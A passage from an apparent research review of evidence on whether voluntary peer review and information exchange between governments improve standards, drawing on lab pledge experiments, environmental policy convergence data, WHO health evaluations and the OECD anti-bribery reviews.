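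Kindness may have weakened the effect of uncertainty. Harstad's reasoning requires players with a high fallback to reject anything short of a full pledge. But some voted yes at their own expense when their partner had a low fallback. When players learned the fallback amounts after pledging, this happened in 19 percent of such votes. That made it less risky to pledge little.

Barrett and Dannenberg found much weaker effects than Lippert and Tremewan, partly because their students graded pledges instead of voting on them. The students could disapprove of a low pledge but could not cancel the deal, and nothing held anyone to a pledge. Lippert and Tremewan's players could veto the deal, and the software enforced the pledges they accepted. Most voluntary exchanges have neither a veto nor enforcement. A state that reads a weak report from a neighbour can complain, but it cannot make its own safe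 practice conditional on the neighbour improving unless it is willing to relax that practice.

The type of problem also matters. Carlsson, Ek and Lange, in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, found that non-binding pledges helped groups reach a threshold, particularly when the smallest contribution decided the outcome. That case resembles an assurance problem, because contributing is worthwhile only if everyone else contributes too. Such differences may be one reason why Goeschl and Soldà (2024), in *(Un)Trustworthy pledges and cooperation in social dilemmas*, call the earlier evidence on pledges inconclusive.

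### Pledges, penalties and reputation

Real agreements often combine several methods, so *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) tested them separately and together. At the National University of Singapore, 371 participants played in groups of three. In each of 18 rounds, players chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units. Production earned them money but raised the risk of a disaster that would wipe out a player's earnings for the round. Selfish players would produce 25.8 units each, with a 60 percent risk of disaster. The best result for the group would be 19.2 units each, with a 33 percent risk.

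The first three rounds had no agreements, to establish how much each player normally produced. After that, some groups made pledges every three rounds. Each player proposed a limit on their own production, the group accepted or rejected the limits by majority vote, and each player then chose whether to join. Some of these groups also fined members for each unit above their pledge. Separately, half of the six versions let players award reputation points to one partner each round at the other's expense. A charity planted a tree in the name of whoever finished with the most points.

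| Version | Average production | Joined | Pledged less than their earlier production | Kept to pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 23.5 | | | |
| Peer evaluation | 23.2 | | | |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges and peer evaluation | 23.5 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges and penalties | 24.0 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
| Pledges, penalties and peer evaluation | 23.6 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

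The last two columns cover only players who joined. None of the additions, alone or together, detectably changed production. Penalties made players more likely to keep their pledges, but players could avoid them by staying out or pledging little. Peer evaluation seemed to halve the share of ambitious pledges when there were no penalties, and penalties seemed to discourage joining when players also evaluated each other. Neither result remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

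The average pledge was between 25 and 27 units, more than players produced, so keeping it required no sacrifice. These agreements would have looked successful if judged only by their compliance rates of 90 percent or more, an error Downs and colleagues warned about.

Players gave fewer reputation points to those who produced more, but losing points did not lead players to produce less afterwards. A contest for a tree may not be a good model of a review by foreign experts. Del Ponte and colleagues also surveyed earlier experiments in which players expressed approval or disapproval of each other. The effects on cooperation ranged from slightly positive to none, and tended to fade.

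### Easier beginnings and common minimums

Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, used a two-stage game to test whether cooperation on an easy task builds the trust needed for a hard one, as diplomats sometimes hope. Some groups began with a task that gave contributors a larger share of the benefit, much as cutting short-lived pollutants also brings a country cleaner air. The easier start did not build more trust, and these groups cooperated less when the task became harder. Pledge and review did not significantly raise cooperation by itself, but it offset the harm from the easy start.

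A different kind of gradual start worked better in *Starting Small*, an experiment by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016). Players faced the same prisoner's dilemma twice and could choose how to divide the stakes between the two rounds. They tended to choose smaller stakes for the first round, which raised their payoffs by more than when the experimenters imposed the same division. This start may have worked better because the first round revealed more about the players. Someone who cooperates in a small prisoner's dilemma gives up something, which is evidence of good intentions, whereas even a free-rider may do an easy task that mostly benefits themselves. States that exchange only information they lose nothing by sharing may likewise learn little about how their partners will behave when more is at stake.

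What negotiators bargain over also matters. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, gave members of four-person groups in Munich different amounts of money and different benefits from a common project. Some groups negotiated individual commitments, with each player deciding only their own. Others had to agree unanimously on what each player would contribute. The rest negotiated a uniform minimum contribution, which was set at the lowest proposal.

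With a uniform minimum, a player who proposes more raises everyone's commitment and cannot end up bound to more than the others, so selfish players have a reason to propose a high figure if enough of them take part. When the software enforced commitments, players invested 83 percent of the best amount for the group under a uniform minimum, 45 percent under individual commitments and 48 percent under full lists. Groups negotiating a list agreed on one only 43 percent of the time. In a separate test with identical players, the difference between lists and uniform minimums disappeared, which suggests that inequality between players made the lists so difficult.

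Without enforcement, investment was lower but still highest under the uniform minimum, at 52 percent compared with 34 percent under each alternative. Players under that rule had committed to 78 percent, so they invested much less than they promised. Schmidt and Ockenfels did not include a version without negotiation, so the experiment ranks the three designs but does not measure how much each increases investment compared with no negotiation.

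These results favour exchanges that aim at a shared minimum over those in which each state only describes its own plans. But a common minimum among nearly two hundred states would fall to whatever the least willing state proposed. Schmidt and Ockenfels therefore suggest starting with a smaller club of major emitters. A minimum raises the laggards' standards only if it exceeds what they already do.

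### Research findings for mayors

The games above test whether people will give something up for others. Exchanges also aim to teach officials what works. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of learning with local leaders in Brazil. Brazilian mayors have considerable power over local policy, so they can often act on what they learn.

In one experiment, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their own municipality. Many then saw the result of a study from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States. On average, those who saw a result moved their estimates towards it, and they gave more weight to larger studies, though about a quarter did not adjust their estimates. They gave no more weight to studies from developing countries than to American ones.

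A larger trial, which measured what municipalities did, covered 1,818 mayors attending a national convention in 2016. Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of them to a 45-minute session on letters reminding people to pay their taxes. Earlier trials, including one in Peru, had found that such letters increase payment. An instructor presented the evidence and an example letter, and the mayors received a short written summary. Of those invited, 37.9 percent attended.

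Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned municipal officials, reaching at least one in 81 percent of the municipalities. About 32 percent of municipalities in the uninvited group used reminders. Attending the session raised the probability of using them by about 10 percentage points, or a third. Because most invited mayors did not come, the effect of an invitation was smaller, at roughly 4 points. The estimated effect of attending is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 21 points.

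Mayors and tax officials were similarly likely to report the change, which makes it less likely that mayors were trying to please the researchers. Officials' estimates of the letters' effect also moved closer to the research findings, so the knowledge seems to have spread within the town hall. But the session may have worked by bringing the letters to mayors' attention, and a plain recommendation without evidence might have done as well. The survey recorded whether municipalities sent reminders but not whether residents paid more tax.

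### From students and mayors to states

These experiments have a major advantage over studies of real agreements because random assignment removes the selection effect. They also refute the strict prediction that selfish players will ignore promises nobody enforces. Schmidt and Ockenfels's players invested a third to a half of the best amount, although theory predicted they would invest nothing.

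The effects are unlikely to be the same size among governments. The players were anonymous and typically earned less than €25, and the games lasted 30 to 90 minutes. A government deals with the same neighbours for decades and answers to voters and campaigners who may hold it to a published promise. Those pressures could make review more effective among states than among students.

Other differences, however, could make cooperation harder among countries than in these games. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that their students saw exact contributions in a common unit. Countries stated their Paris pledges in different terms, such as total emissions or emissions relative to a forecast, which makes their efforts hard to compare. The temptation to free-ride also generally grows with the number of participants, and these games had between two and five. A ministry may not behave like a conditional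 cooperator, since its decisions pass through many officials and interest groups.

Dannenberg also co-wrote a 2022 study of the Paris pledges, which found that countries with the most ambitious plans are also the most likely to carry them out, according to Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?* In her laboratory, a high pledge was a much less reliable sign of a high contribution. States may take public promises more seriously than students do. Another possible explanation is that governments that already intend to cut emissions pledge more, in which case the pledge reflects their plans without changing them.

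The Brazilian trial avoids some of these problems, since the mayors were officials making real policy decisions. However, Hjort and colleagues deliberately chose a policy that was cheap, simple and uncontroversial, and a trusted national association hosted the session. Governments may be more suspicious of evidence from a rival. The mayors also had a clearer incentive to act than governments do in many exchanges between states. A town that sends reminder letters collects more tax whatever the next town does, whereas a government that tightens its safety rules may lose business to countries that do not. The trial does not show whether research findings would persuade a government to accept that loss.

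## Statistical comparisons of national policies over time

Researchers can also compare many countries' rules over several decades to see whether the rules of states that share more forums grow more alike. Environmental policy has some of the best data for this, because many pollution rules are numerical and most industrialised countries have adopted some.

### Forty environmental policies

*Environmental Policy Convergence* (Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer, 2008) compared 40 policies, ranging from lead in petrol to forest protection, in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000 across 24 countries. Twenty-one were European, and the others were Japan, Mexico and the United States. Experts on each country filled in a questionnaire, and the researchers checked the answers against existing databases.

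The researchers then scored how similar the countries were in each of 276 pairs. For all 40 policies, they checked whether both countries had the policy. For 28 they also checked whether both used the same instrument, such as a limit or a tax, and for 21 they compared the exact numbers, making 89 items in total. A pair scored 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, except on the numbers, where the score fell from 1 towards 0 as the gap widened relative to the range across countries. If that range was 4 units and two countries' limits differed by 1, the pair scored 0.75. Convergence was the rise in a pair's total score over a decade, as a percentage of the maximum, leaving out items on which the pair already matched completely.

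The average pair of countries was 4 percent similar in 1970 and 56 percent similar in 2000. However, two countries that both lacked a policy scored 0, as if they differed. If neither limited lead discharges in 1970 and both did in 2000, they counted as having converged. Much of the rise therefore reflects the spread of new policies. On average, the share of countries with a given policy rose from 11 to 78 percent. By 2000 the average pair scored 65 percent on whether policies existed, but only 33 percent on the exact numbers.

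A more conventional measure shows less convergence in the numerical limits. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, fell from 0.73 in 1980 to 0.68 in 2000. Holzinger and colleagues distrusted this measure because a few unusual countries can dominate it. For carbon monoxide from cars, the coefficient rose from 0.30 to 1.03 during the 1980s, although most countries' limits moved closer together.

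### Separating communication from law

To measure the effect of binding law, Holzinger and colleagues recorded whether both countries in a pair belonged to the European Union. They also built an index of the other international institutions that both had joined, weighted by each institution's power to oblige its members. For communication, they built a second index from shared membership in 35 institutions, including the EU. They weighted each institution by its "communicative potential", meaning how often its members interact and on how many subjects, and by how long the countries had belonged. They included length of membership because they reasoned that regular contact influences a state gradually over years, whereas a treaty changes its law once, when it joins.

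The study then used regression, which estimates how much one factor matters while holding others constant, on 828 observations (276 country pairs over three decades). With all factors included, each unit of the communication index was associated with 0.116 percentage points more convergence over a decade, each unit of the index of binding institutions with 0.484 points more, and joint EU membership with 3.0 points more.

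The two indices have different scales, so multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of its index (30.8 for communication and 8.2 for binding institutions) allows a fairer comparison. This gives 3.6 points for communication and 4.0 for binding institutions. The average pair became about 17 points more similar per decade, so both effects are nontrivial, but neither explains most of the change.

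In *Conclusion*, the final chapter of a book on the same data, Knill, Holzinger and Arts write that communication is as important as binding law. The estimates support this only in the full model. In a simpler model without trade, income and other domestic factors, the effect of communication falls to 1.7 points and that of binding institutions rises to 5.0. The simpler model explains 58 percent of the variation in convergence and the full one 59 percent. Both models also control for differences between decades, which account for an unknown part of those percentages, so the study does not show what share of convergence communication explains.

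The results also depend on the type of policy. The table gives the points of convergence per decade associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each index, using the full set of factors.

| Items compared | Communication | Binding institutions |
|---|---|---|
| All 89 items | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Whether a policy exists | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| Exact numbers | −2.1 | 3.9 |
| Policies with a binding international rule | 4.1 | 4.4 |
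| Policies without one | 1.8 | 4.0 |

In this table, communication has its largest effect on whether a policy exists and a slightly negative effect on the exact limits. Officials may get the idea of regulating a pollutant from a meeting and then set the limit according to local conditions. The last row is the most relevant to voluntary exchanges. Where no binding rule existed, the effect of communication was only 1.8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

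A simpler comparison also suggests that contact between governments does not by itself make their policies alike. EU governments have unusually close contact with each other, yet in 2000 the average pair of EU members was 46 percent similar on policies without a binding rule, compared with 45 percent for the average pair in the whole sample. On policies with a binding rule, the average EU pair was 82 percent similar, compared with 67 percent for the whole sample.

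### Stricter limits on heavy metals

The policies converged upward, becoming stricter as well as more alike. Holzinger and colleagues (2009) followed 17 numerical standards from 1970 to 2005 and found that 865 of 918 changes, or 94 percent, were upward. They counted every first adoption of a limit as upward, however lax. Knill and colleagues also report that the average gap between countries' policies and the strictest available option shrank.

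Holzinger and colleagues' best example of countries converging on stricter standards without a binding international rule is limits on heavy metals in industrial waste water. On average, these limits became much stricter, even though competition should have loosened them, since cleaning waste water raises a factory's costs.

| Average limit (milligrams per litre) | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
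| Lead | 5.05 | 2.38 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Copper | 12.60 | 5.92 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Zinc | 5.00 | 3.60 | 3.00 | 2.19 |
| Chromium | 25.25 | 11.80 | 1.67 | 0.95 |
| Countries with a policy | 6 | 10 | 17 | 23 |

The 1970 averages cover at most six countries, so one very lax limit could have raised them substantially. Some of the later decline came from countries adopting strict limits for the first time, not from countries tightening existing ones. Even so, almost every country in the sample had a policy by 2000, and the average limit for lead was about a fourteenth of its 1970 level.

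Holzinger and colleagues attribute much of this to information exchange, citing case studies. Discussions in the EU about a common water policy led laggards to adopt the leaders' limits, and Hungary copied Germany's. This is good evidence that exchanges can raise standards without a legal duty, but the governments were preparing common rules at the time. Some may have acted early because they expected a binding limit, a motive they would not have in an exchange with no prospect of a treaty.

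Several Eastern European countries adopted extremely strict limits for the sake of their reputation but did not apply them. In the 1990s some of them, and Mexico, relaxed their zinc limits to what the 2009 paper calls "realistic" levels. This appears in the data as a fall in protection, although a river may benefit more from a moderate limit that inspectors enforce than from a strict one they ignore.

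Bathing water standards seem to show the opposite trend. The average permitted level of coliform bacteria, a sign of sewage, rose from 1,000 to about 7,600 between 1970 and 2000, even though a binding rule applied from 1980. But the number of countries with a limit grew from 5 to 22 over the same years. Countries setting a limit for the first time could have raised the average by choosing laxer ones, without any country relaxing its existing limit.

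Holzinger and colleagues found no sign that trade weakened environmental laws, contrary to what one would expect from the free-riding problem. Knill and colleagues warn, however, that laggards can adopt strict rules to protect their reputation and then save their firms money by not enforcing them. A race to the bottom might therefore occur in enforcement, which Holzinger and colleagues did not measure.

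### Selection and overlap

Countries may join the same forums because they already think alike. Holzinger and colleagues argue that governments don't join an organisation as broad as the UN because of their views on pollution, though they concede that like-minded states may join an environmental treaty. They add that states with the same preferences may still adopt different policies, because each is tempted to free-ride, so a treaty can affect what they do. This argument applies better to treaties than to exchanges, which do not remove the temptation to free-ride. Holzinger and colleagues generally measured memberships at the start of each decade and convergence during it. This makes it less likely that convergence caused the memberships, but a lasting commitment to the environment could still have caused both.

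The researchers predicted that binding institutions would not make countries converge on policies that no binding rule covers. Yet the estimated effect on those policies was 4.0 points, the same as for all policies together. The index of binding institutions must therefore reflect something besides legal duty. If that is contact between officials, the study understates the effect of communication. If states that join many institutions are keener on regulation to begin with, selection has probably inflated both estimates.

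The two indices also overlap, and Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of law and communication are hard to separate. If a country joins a binding treaty in 1978 and takes ten years to carry it out, the treaty's effect may look like an effect of communication, because the communication index grows with years of membership. The five Eastern European countries in the sample were negotiating to join the EU by 2000, which gave them a reason to copy its rules before any law required it. In a study that counts only actual EU members, this copying could also look like an effect of communication.

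The 276 pairs are not independent observations, because each country appears in 23 of them. One change in German law therefore affects 23 scores. Holzinger and colleagues accept that this may cause some bias but expect it to be limited. The bias would matter most for the estimated effect of communication in the simpler model, which only just reaches statistical significance. Exchanges probably helped environmental policies to spread, but these data are not enough to show by how much.

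### A comparison with non-participants

Since 1999 European governments have coordinated their university systems through the voluntary Bologna Process. One aim was a common sequence of degrees, so that a bachelor's degree from one country would be recognised in another. Voegtle, Knill and Dobbins (2011), in *To what extent does transnational communication drive cross-national policy convergence?*, compared degree structures and quality assurance (checks on whether courses are good enough) in participating countries and a control group outside the process.

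Participants converged more than the control group, but the control group also moved towards the participants' policies. The researchers take this as evidence that policies spread beyond the process. If they are right, comparing the two groups understates the effect of the process. But growing competition for foreign students could also have moved both groups in the same direction, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. Nearly all European countries joined, so the control group had to come mostly from elsewhere, and its members differ from the participants in many other ways.

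Participants may have found it harder to put the policies into practice. Voegtle, who also publishes as Vögtle, later wrote a chapter on the first 20 years of the process for *Globalizing Higher Education* (2023). The chapter's title calls those years "a story of success, a story of failure" and pairs policy convergence with "(non-) implementation".

Choosing a degree structure is close to a pure coordination problem, so outsiders have a reason to copy a popular format. Adopting the same sequence of degrees does not necessarily make universities better, so this case shows that voluntary exchange can make national practices more similar, but it is weak evidence about whether exchange leads to safer standards.

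### Adopting a law and enforcing it

Insider trading is buying or selling shares based on important information that the public doesn't have. Laws against it are easier to pass than to enforce. In 1990, 34 countries had such a law, but only nine of them had ever prosecuted anyone under it.

Bach and Newman (2010), in *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, analysed the adoption and enforcement of insider trading rules separately in 116 countries from 1977 to 2006. Countries whose regulators had direct ties to a powerful foreign regulator were more likely to adopt the rules. Countries in the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a forum for spreading good practice among financial regulators, were more likely to enforce them after adoption.

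This is the opposite of the prediction that exchanges change laws more than enforcement. Enforcement may depend on skills that officials can learn from colleagues abroad, such as how to trace suspicious trades, while passing a law may depend more on pressure from a country with a large market. That would fit Chayes and Chayes's argument that states often fail for lack of capacity. But a regulator with enough staff to take part in an international forum may also have enough to bring cases. Bach and Newman (2014), in *Domestic drivers of transgovernmental regulatory cooperation*, examined why regulators join such networks, a question they say research had neglected.

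*The international and domestic determinants of insider trading laws* explains both adoption and enforcement differently. In its account, governments compete for investment by protecting shareholders, and the strength of this pressure depends on electoral rules. If so, competition raised standards here instead of lowering them, and the countries under the most pressure to reassure investors may also have been the most eager to join networks.

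Enforcement does not guarantee better conduct either. *The Placebo Effect of Insider Dealing Regulation* (2025) argues that insider dealing laws in Europe, the United Kingdom and the United States have so far failed to achieve their goal, and may even help insiders profit at the expense of ordinary investors. The paper examines how the laws work and does not estimate how much insider trading there would be without them, but its argument does mean that a rise in adoption or enforcement is weak evidence that investors are safer.

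### Health evaluations before COVID-19

The closest example of voluntary peer review in safety comes from public health. The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement, require states to report each year on their own capacity to detect and contain disease. In 2016 the World Health Organization (WHO) added a voluntary review, the Joint External Evaluation. A country that requests one first assesses itself, and foreign experts then visit and score it from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity) on dozens of indicators in 19 areas, including laboratories, immunisation and emergency planning. The WHO encourages countries to publish the results, and donors can pay to fix the weaknesses, so a country may gain money as well as information.

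By October 2022, 115 countries had completed an evaluation and 103 had published the report, according to *Key features of sustainable capacities for risk communication in health emergencies*. Of the published reports, 44 came from Africa and only two from the Americas. Most of the countries were poor or middle-income, according to *Governing and Measuring Health Security*. The selection effect may be unusual here, with countries that have weak defences more likely to volunteer because they have more to gain from advice and funding.

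Some evaluated countries later improved. Uganda's overall score rose from 50 percent in 2017 to 60 percent in 2021, according to *Building National Health Security Through a Rapid Self-Assessment and Annual Operational Plan*. Of 49 indicators, 17 improved, 31 stayed the same and one declined. Sierra Leone's capacities also improved between 2016 and 2021, and *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* credits this to the country's use of many of the WHO's evaluation and planning tools.

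These gains are hard to interpret. Uganda's first score came from outside experts and its second from a self-assessment. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* compares 1,445 pairs of self-reported and external scores from 93 states between 2016 and 2023 and finds that the self-reported scores were higher overall. The gap has narrowed, and in the 2022 and 2023 assessments the two sources did not differ significantly on 25 of 28 indicators. Part of Uganda's ten-point gain may still reflect the change of assessor, and neither country's record shows what would have happened without an evaluation.

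Regional averages can also mislead when the set of reporting states changes from year to year. *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* gives average self-reported scores for the Western Pacific of 68 percent in 2021 (22 states reporting), 72 percent in 2022 (19 states) and 66 percent in 2023 (26 states). Much of the apparent rise and fall may come from which states reported.

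The scores also count both services that can directly benefit people and planning documents. Uganda earned the top mark on an immunisation indicator because every district could deliver vaccines, and the lowest mark on an emergency indicator because officials had not finished a draft plan. A country could raise its average by finishing several plans without becoming much better at stopping an outbreak.

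*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores with their COVID-19 deaths per million people up to July 2020. The correlation was 0.37, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so countries with higher scores tended, if anything, to report more deaths. The paper also examined how quickly countries found their first case. Countries at greater risk of importing the virus from China tended to find one sooner, so early detection may reflect travel more than good surveillance.

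A 2024 study of 96 countries, *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases*, found that evaluation scores had limited value for predicting COVID-19 outcomes, and that progress on hunger, education and employment was more strongly associated with good outcomes. But higher evaluation scores were associated with lower death rates from other infectious diseases. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites an earlier study with a similar finding for self-reported scores. From 2010 to 2016, a 10 percent higher score was associated with 14 to 20 percent fewer outbreaks that crossed borders.

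The scores may therefore measure readiness for familiar diseases better than readiness for a new pandemic. Wealth complicates even the favourable results, because rich countries tend to have both better laboratories and fewer deaths from infection. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) therefore adjusts for wealth, health spending, access to care and the age of the population. Countries with good laboratories also identify more of their COVID-19 deaths, so a country with a high score could report a high death rate even if it handled the disease well.

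### What the designs can detect

The studies differ in how they estimate what would have happened without an exchange, and in how far they follow its effects.

| Evidence | Comparison | Level of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Holzinger and colleagues | Pairs of countries with more or fewer shared institutions | Rules on paper |
| Voegtle and colleagues | Participants and non-participants | Rules on paper |
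| Bach and Newman | Countries with and without network ties | Rules on paper and enforcement |
| Health capacities in Uganda and Sierra Leone | The same country in earlier years | Plans and capacity |
| Health scores and COVID-19 | Countries with high and low scores | Deaths |

The Bologna study has the clearest comparison group, but it covers only written policy in a field where safety is not at stake. The COVID-19 studies come closest to measuring harm, but they test whether preparedness scores predict deaths, not whether being evaluated prevents them. Even a perfect correlation between scores and deaths would not show that the evaluations had made countries better prepared.

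The health data could support a better test because all states have to report their own capacity every year, whether or not they ask for an evaluation, and countries have had evaluations in different years. Researchers could compare how self-reported scores changed after an evaluation with how they changed over the same years in similar countries that had not yet had one. They would have to allow for revisions to the scoring tools and for countries reporting more honestly after outsiders had checked their claims, which could lower a country's score even if the evaluation had improved its defences.

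## Surveys, interviews and enforcement records from the OECD's anti-bribery reviews

Bribery of foreign officials is close to a pure free-riding problem, since a government that prosecutes its own exporters may cause them to lose contracts to foreign rivals. The United States accepted that risk alone in 1977, when its Foreign Corrupt Practices Act made it a crime for companies to bribe officials abroad. Many European governments still tolerated such bribes and even encouraged them through tax benefits, as Jongen (2021) recounts in *Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms*. After years of American lobbying, the OECD countries and a few others agreed on the Anti-Bribery Convention in 1997, and they have reviewed each other under it since 1999.

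### How a review works

The 46 parties meet three times a year in Paris as the Working Group on Bribery. They review each other in rounds called phases. Phase 1 compares a country's statutes with the convention, and Phase 2 examines whether its police, prosecutors and courts are equipped to apply them. Phases 3 and 4, which began in 2010 and 2016, focus on investigations, convictions and recommendations that governments have not yet carried out.

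An OECD guide (2024) describes each step of a review. The Group consults the country under review and names two other members as lead examiners, and those governments choose the experts. The reviewed government answers a standard questionnaire and further questions about its situation. Meanwhile, the OECD publicly invites companies, campaigners and others to send evidence. In Phase 4, the examiners and OECD staff spend two to four days in the country, where they question prosecutors, police, tax officials and judges and meet people from business and civil society. The government does not have to reveal anything that its laws protect.

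The examiners and staff draft a report, the government comments on it, and the whole Group debates it. The Group adopts reports by "consensus minus one", so the reviewed country cannot veto the findings, though it can have its objections included. The OECD then publishes the report with a press release.

Within 24 months the government must report in writing on what it has done, and the Group judges whether it has implemented each recommendation fully, partially or not at all. By October 2022 the United States had fully implemented five of its nine recommendations, partially implemented three and not implemented one, according to the OECD (2022). By December 2025 Lithuania had left eight of its 49 recommendations undone, according to *OECD Acknowledges Lithuania's Significant Progress in Implementing Foreign Bribery Recommendations* (2025), from its anti-corruption agency, the Special Investigation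 Service.

The Group can put increasing pressure on a government that keeps failing its reviews. It can demand a report at every meeting, write to the responsible minister, ask the country's ambassador to attend, or send a mission to meet ministers. It can make the country repeat a review phase. It can also warn businesses publicly to take extra care with companies from that country, which hurts firms as well as officials.

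The treaty makes these reviews compulsory, unlike the health evaluations, so anything they achieve is closer to an upper limit for voluntary exchanges than to a typical result.

### What participants report

In 2015 Jongen sent a survey to 192 people who had recently taken part in the Working Group, and 74 replied, of whom 66 were national delegates and eight were OECD staff. She also interviewed 17 participants between 2014 and 2020. The table combines the two most favourable answers to each question.

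| Statement about the Working Group | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Without it, information on other members' practices would be hard to get | 84% |
| It exerts peer pressure, to a large extent or completely | 76% |
| It exerts public pressure, to a large extent or completely | 51% |
| I feel under pressure to carry out its recommendations (delegates only) | 90% |
| Its reports are accurate, to a large extent or completely | 72% |
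| It leads members to learn from each other, to a large extent or completely | just under 70% |
| Peer review is an appropriate way to assess states on corruption | 97% |

Respondents rated mutual learning higher than technical help, at an average of 2.9 against 2.4 on a four-point scale. In interviews, delegates described mostly practical learning. Law enforcement officials from different countries discuss how to investigate bribes paid abroad and later know whom to call for evidence. Filling in the questionnaire can also be useful, because it forces ministries that rarely discuss foreign bribery to do so.

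The delegates interviewed dread a repeat evaluation, which one called "the very worst of the bad things that could happen to us", because it takes up the time of officials across several ministries. The threat of one has pushed some governments into at least minimal action. But the pressure falls mainly on the delegates who attend the meetings in Paris. A delegate from a justice ministry may find that the finance ministry feels hardly bound by what the Group decided. Another delegate said that news of a negative evaluation "hardly caused a stir" in the government. Voters seldom care about bribes paid in another country, and several delegates said the subject had become less of a priority for their governments.

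Jongen concludes that the reviews create openness, pressure and learning, but that these lead to enforcement only where there is political will. She measured perceptions, so she makes no claim about cause. More than 60 percent of the people she contacted did not reply, and those who replied may have been more committed than those who did not. Her survey did not include ambassadors, companies, campaigners or the ministers who set prosecutors' budgets. Delegates have a reason to think well of their own forum, so their doubts about its power over an indifferent government are more convincing.

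### Disguised questions in Vietnam

Data on perceptions and prosecutions do not show whether companies pay fewer bribes. Asking companies directly is unreliable, and the convention makes it less reliable, because a company that risks prosecution at home has more reason both to stop bribing and to deny that it bribes. A fall in admitted bribery could therefore reflect less bribery or more denial.

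Jensen and Malesky (2018), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, got round this with a list experiment among foreign companies in Vietnam. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups and show both the same list of activities, except that one group's list also includes the sensitive activity, here paying a bribe. Respondents say how many of the activities they have engaged in, but not which. In an invented example, if companies with the short list report 1.8 activities on average and those with the long list report 2.1, the difference of 0.3 implies that about 30 percent of companies paid a bribe, although nobody can tell which ones did.

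The study compared companies from countries inside and outside the convention, before and after the reviews turned to enforcement in Phase 3. After 2010, companies from member countries bribed less relative to the others. The comparison rules out causes that affected all foreign investors in Vietnam alike, such as a local crackdown. Because the survey question about bribery was disguised, it is also unlikely that companies had merely become more discreet.

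It is harder to be sure that the reviews caused the change, because companies from member countries faced other pressures at about the same time. Britain passed its Bribery Act in 2010, and American prosecutors can pursue foreign companies too. The investigations and settlements that they closed or ended early in 2025 involved the Canadian aircraft maker Bombardier, Toyota's Thai subsidiary and the engineering group ABB. A Japanese or European firm in Vietnam may therefore have become more careful because of American prosecutors rather than the OECD's examiners. The study also covers only one host country, and a list experiment gives only a rough estimate unless the sample is large. It is still the best evidence that an arrangement with strong peer review has changed conduct, which almost no other study in this field has tried to measure.

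### Laws in nearly every country, cases in a few

The convention has been a success on paper. Most parties now have legislation broadly in line with it, according to *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle* (Bonucci and Maia Daniel, 2026). Nicola Bonucci, a former legal director of the OECD, and Maia Daniel both took part in the Group's 2026 consultation on its next round of reviews.

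Enforcement is much more limited. The latest totals, in the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026), cover 1999 to the end of 2024. Over that period, the parties convicted or otherwise sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, and imposed another 201 administrative or civil sanctions. That is about 29 individuals a year across all the parties. Companies from these countries and Ukraine account for more than two thirds of world exports. Sixteen of the 46 parties have never reported a sanction of any kind.

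The trend is mixed. Criminal sanctions against individuals fell from roughly 30 a year up to 2021 to around 22 a year afterwards, while cases against companies grew, largely through settlements without a trial. The number of open investigations barely changed. Some countries have started to act. An earlier OECD publication that Jongen cites found that 21 of 44 parties had never concluded a foreign bribery case, and that share seems to have since fallen to about a third, although the two counts may not use exactly the same definition.

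Small export sectors may explain some of the empty records but not all of them, since several large exporters, as Jongen notes, don't actively enforce the convention. Lack of capacity is not a good explanation for all the gaps either, because the staff and money that a state gives to foreign bribery are, as Jongen puts it, often a political choice. Norway can afford more investigators, but in March 2025 the Group found that it had made limited progress on matters including legislation and the capacity of its economic crime unit. The Group agreed to write to the justice ministers of Norway and Spain, and asked Denmark's ambassador to attend the next meeting because Denmark's reports were late, according to the OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025).

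These results match the predictions for a free-riding problem, though nobody knows how many cases there would have been without the reviews. Researchers could compare countries reviewed in different years, as they could with the health evaluations, but the published totals make that difficult. Participants in the 2026 consultation asked the OECD to break its data down by year. The figures also come from the governments themselves. Bonucci and Maia Daniel point out that self-reporting fails exactly when a government stops enforcing or reports selectively, because unopened cases appear in the statistics late, if at all.

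### The American pause

For most of the convention's life, the United States brought more cases than any other country. In the last full US review, summarised in *With its strong enforcement record the United States confirms its leading role* (2020), the OECD commended a significant rise in enforcement. On 10 February 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement to Further American Economic and National Security".

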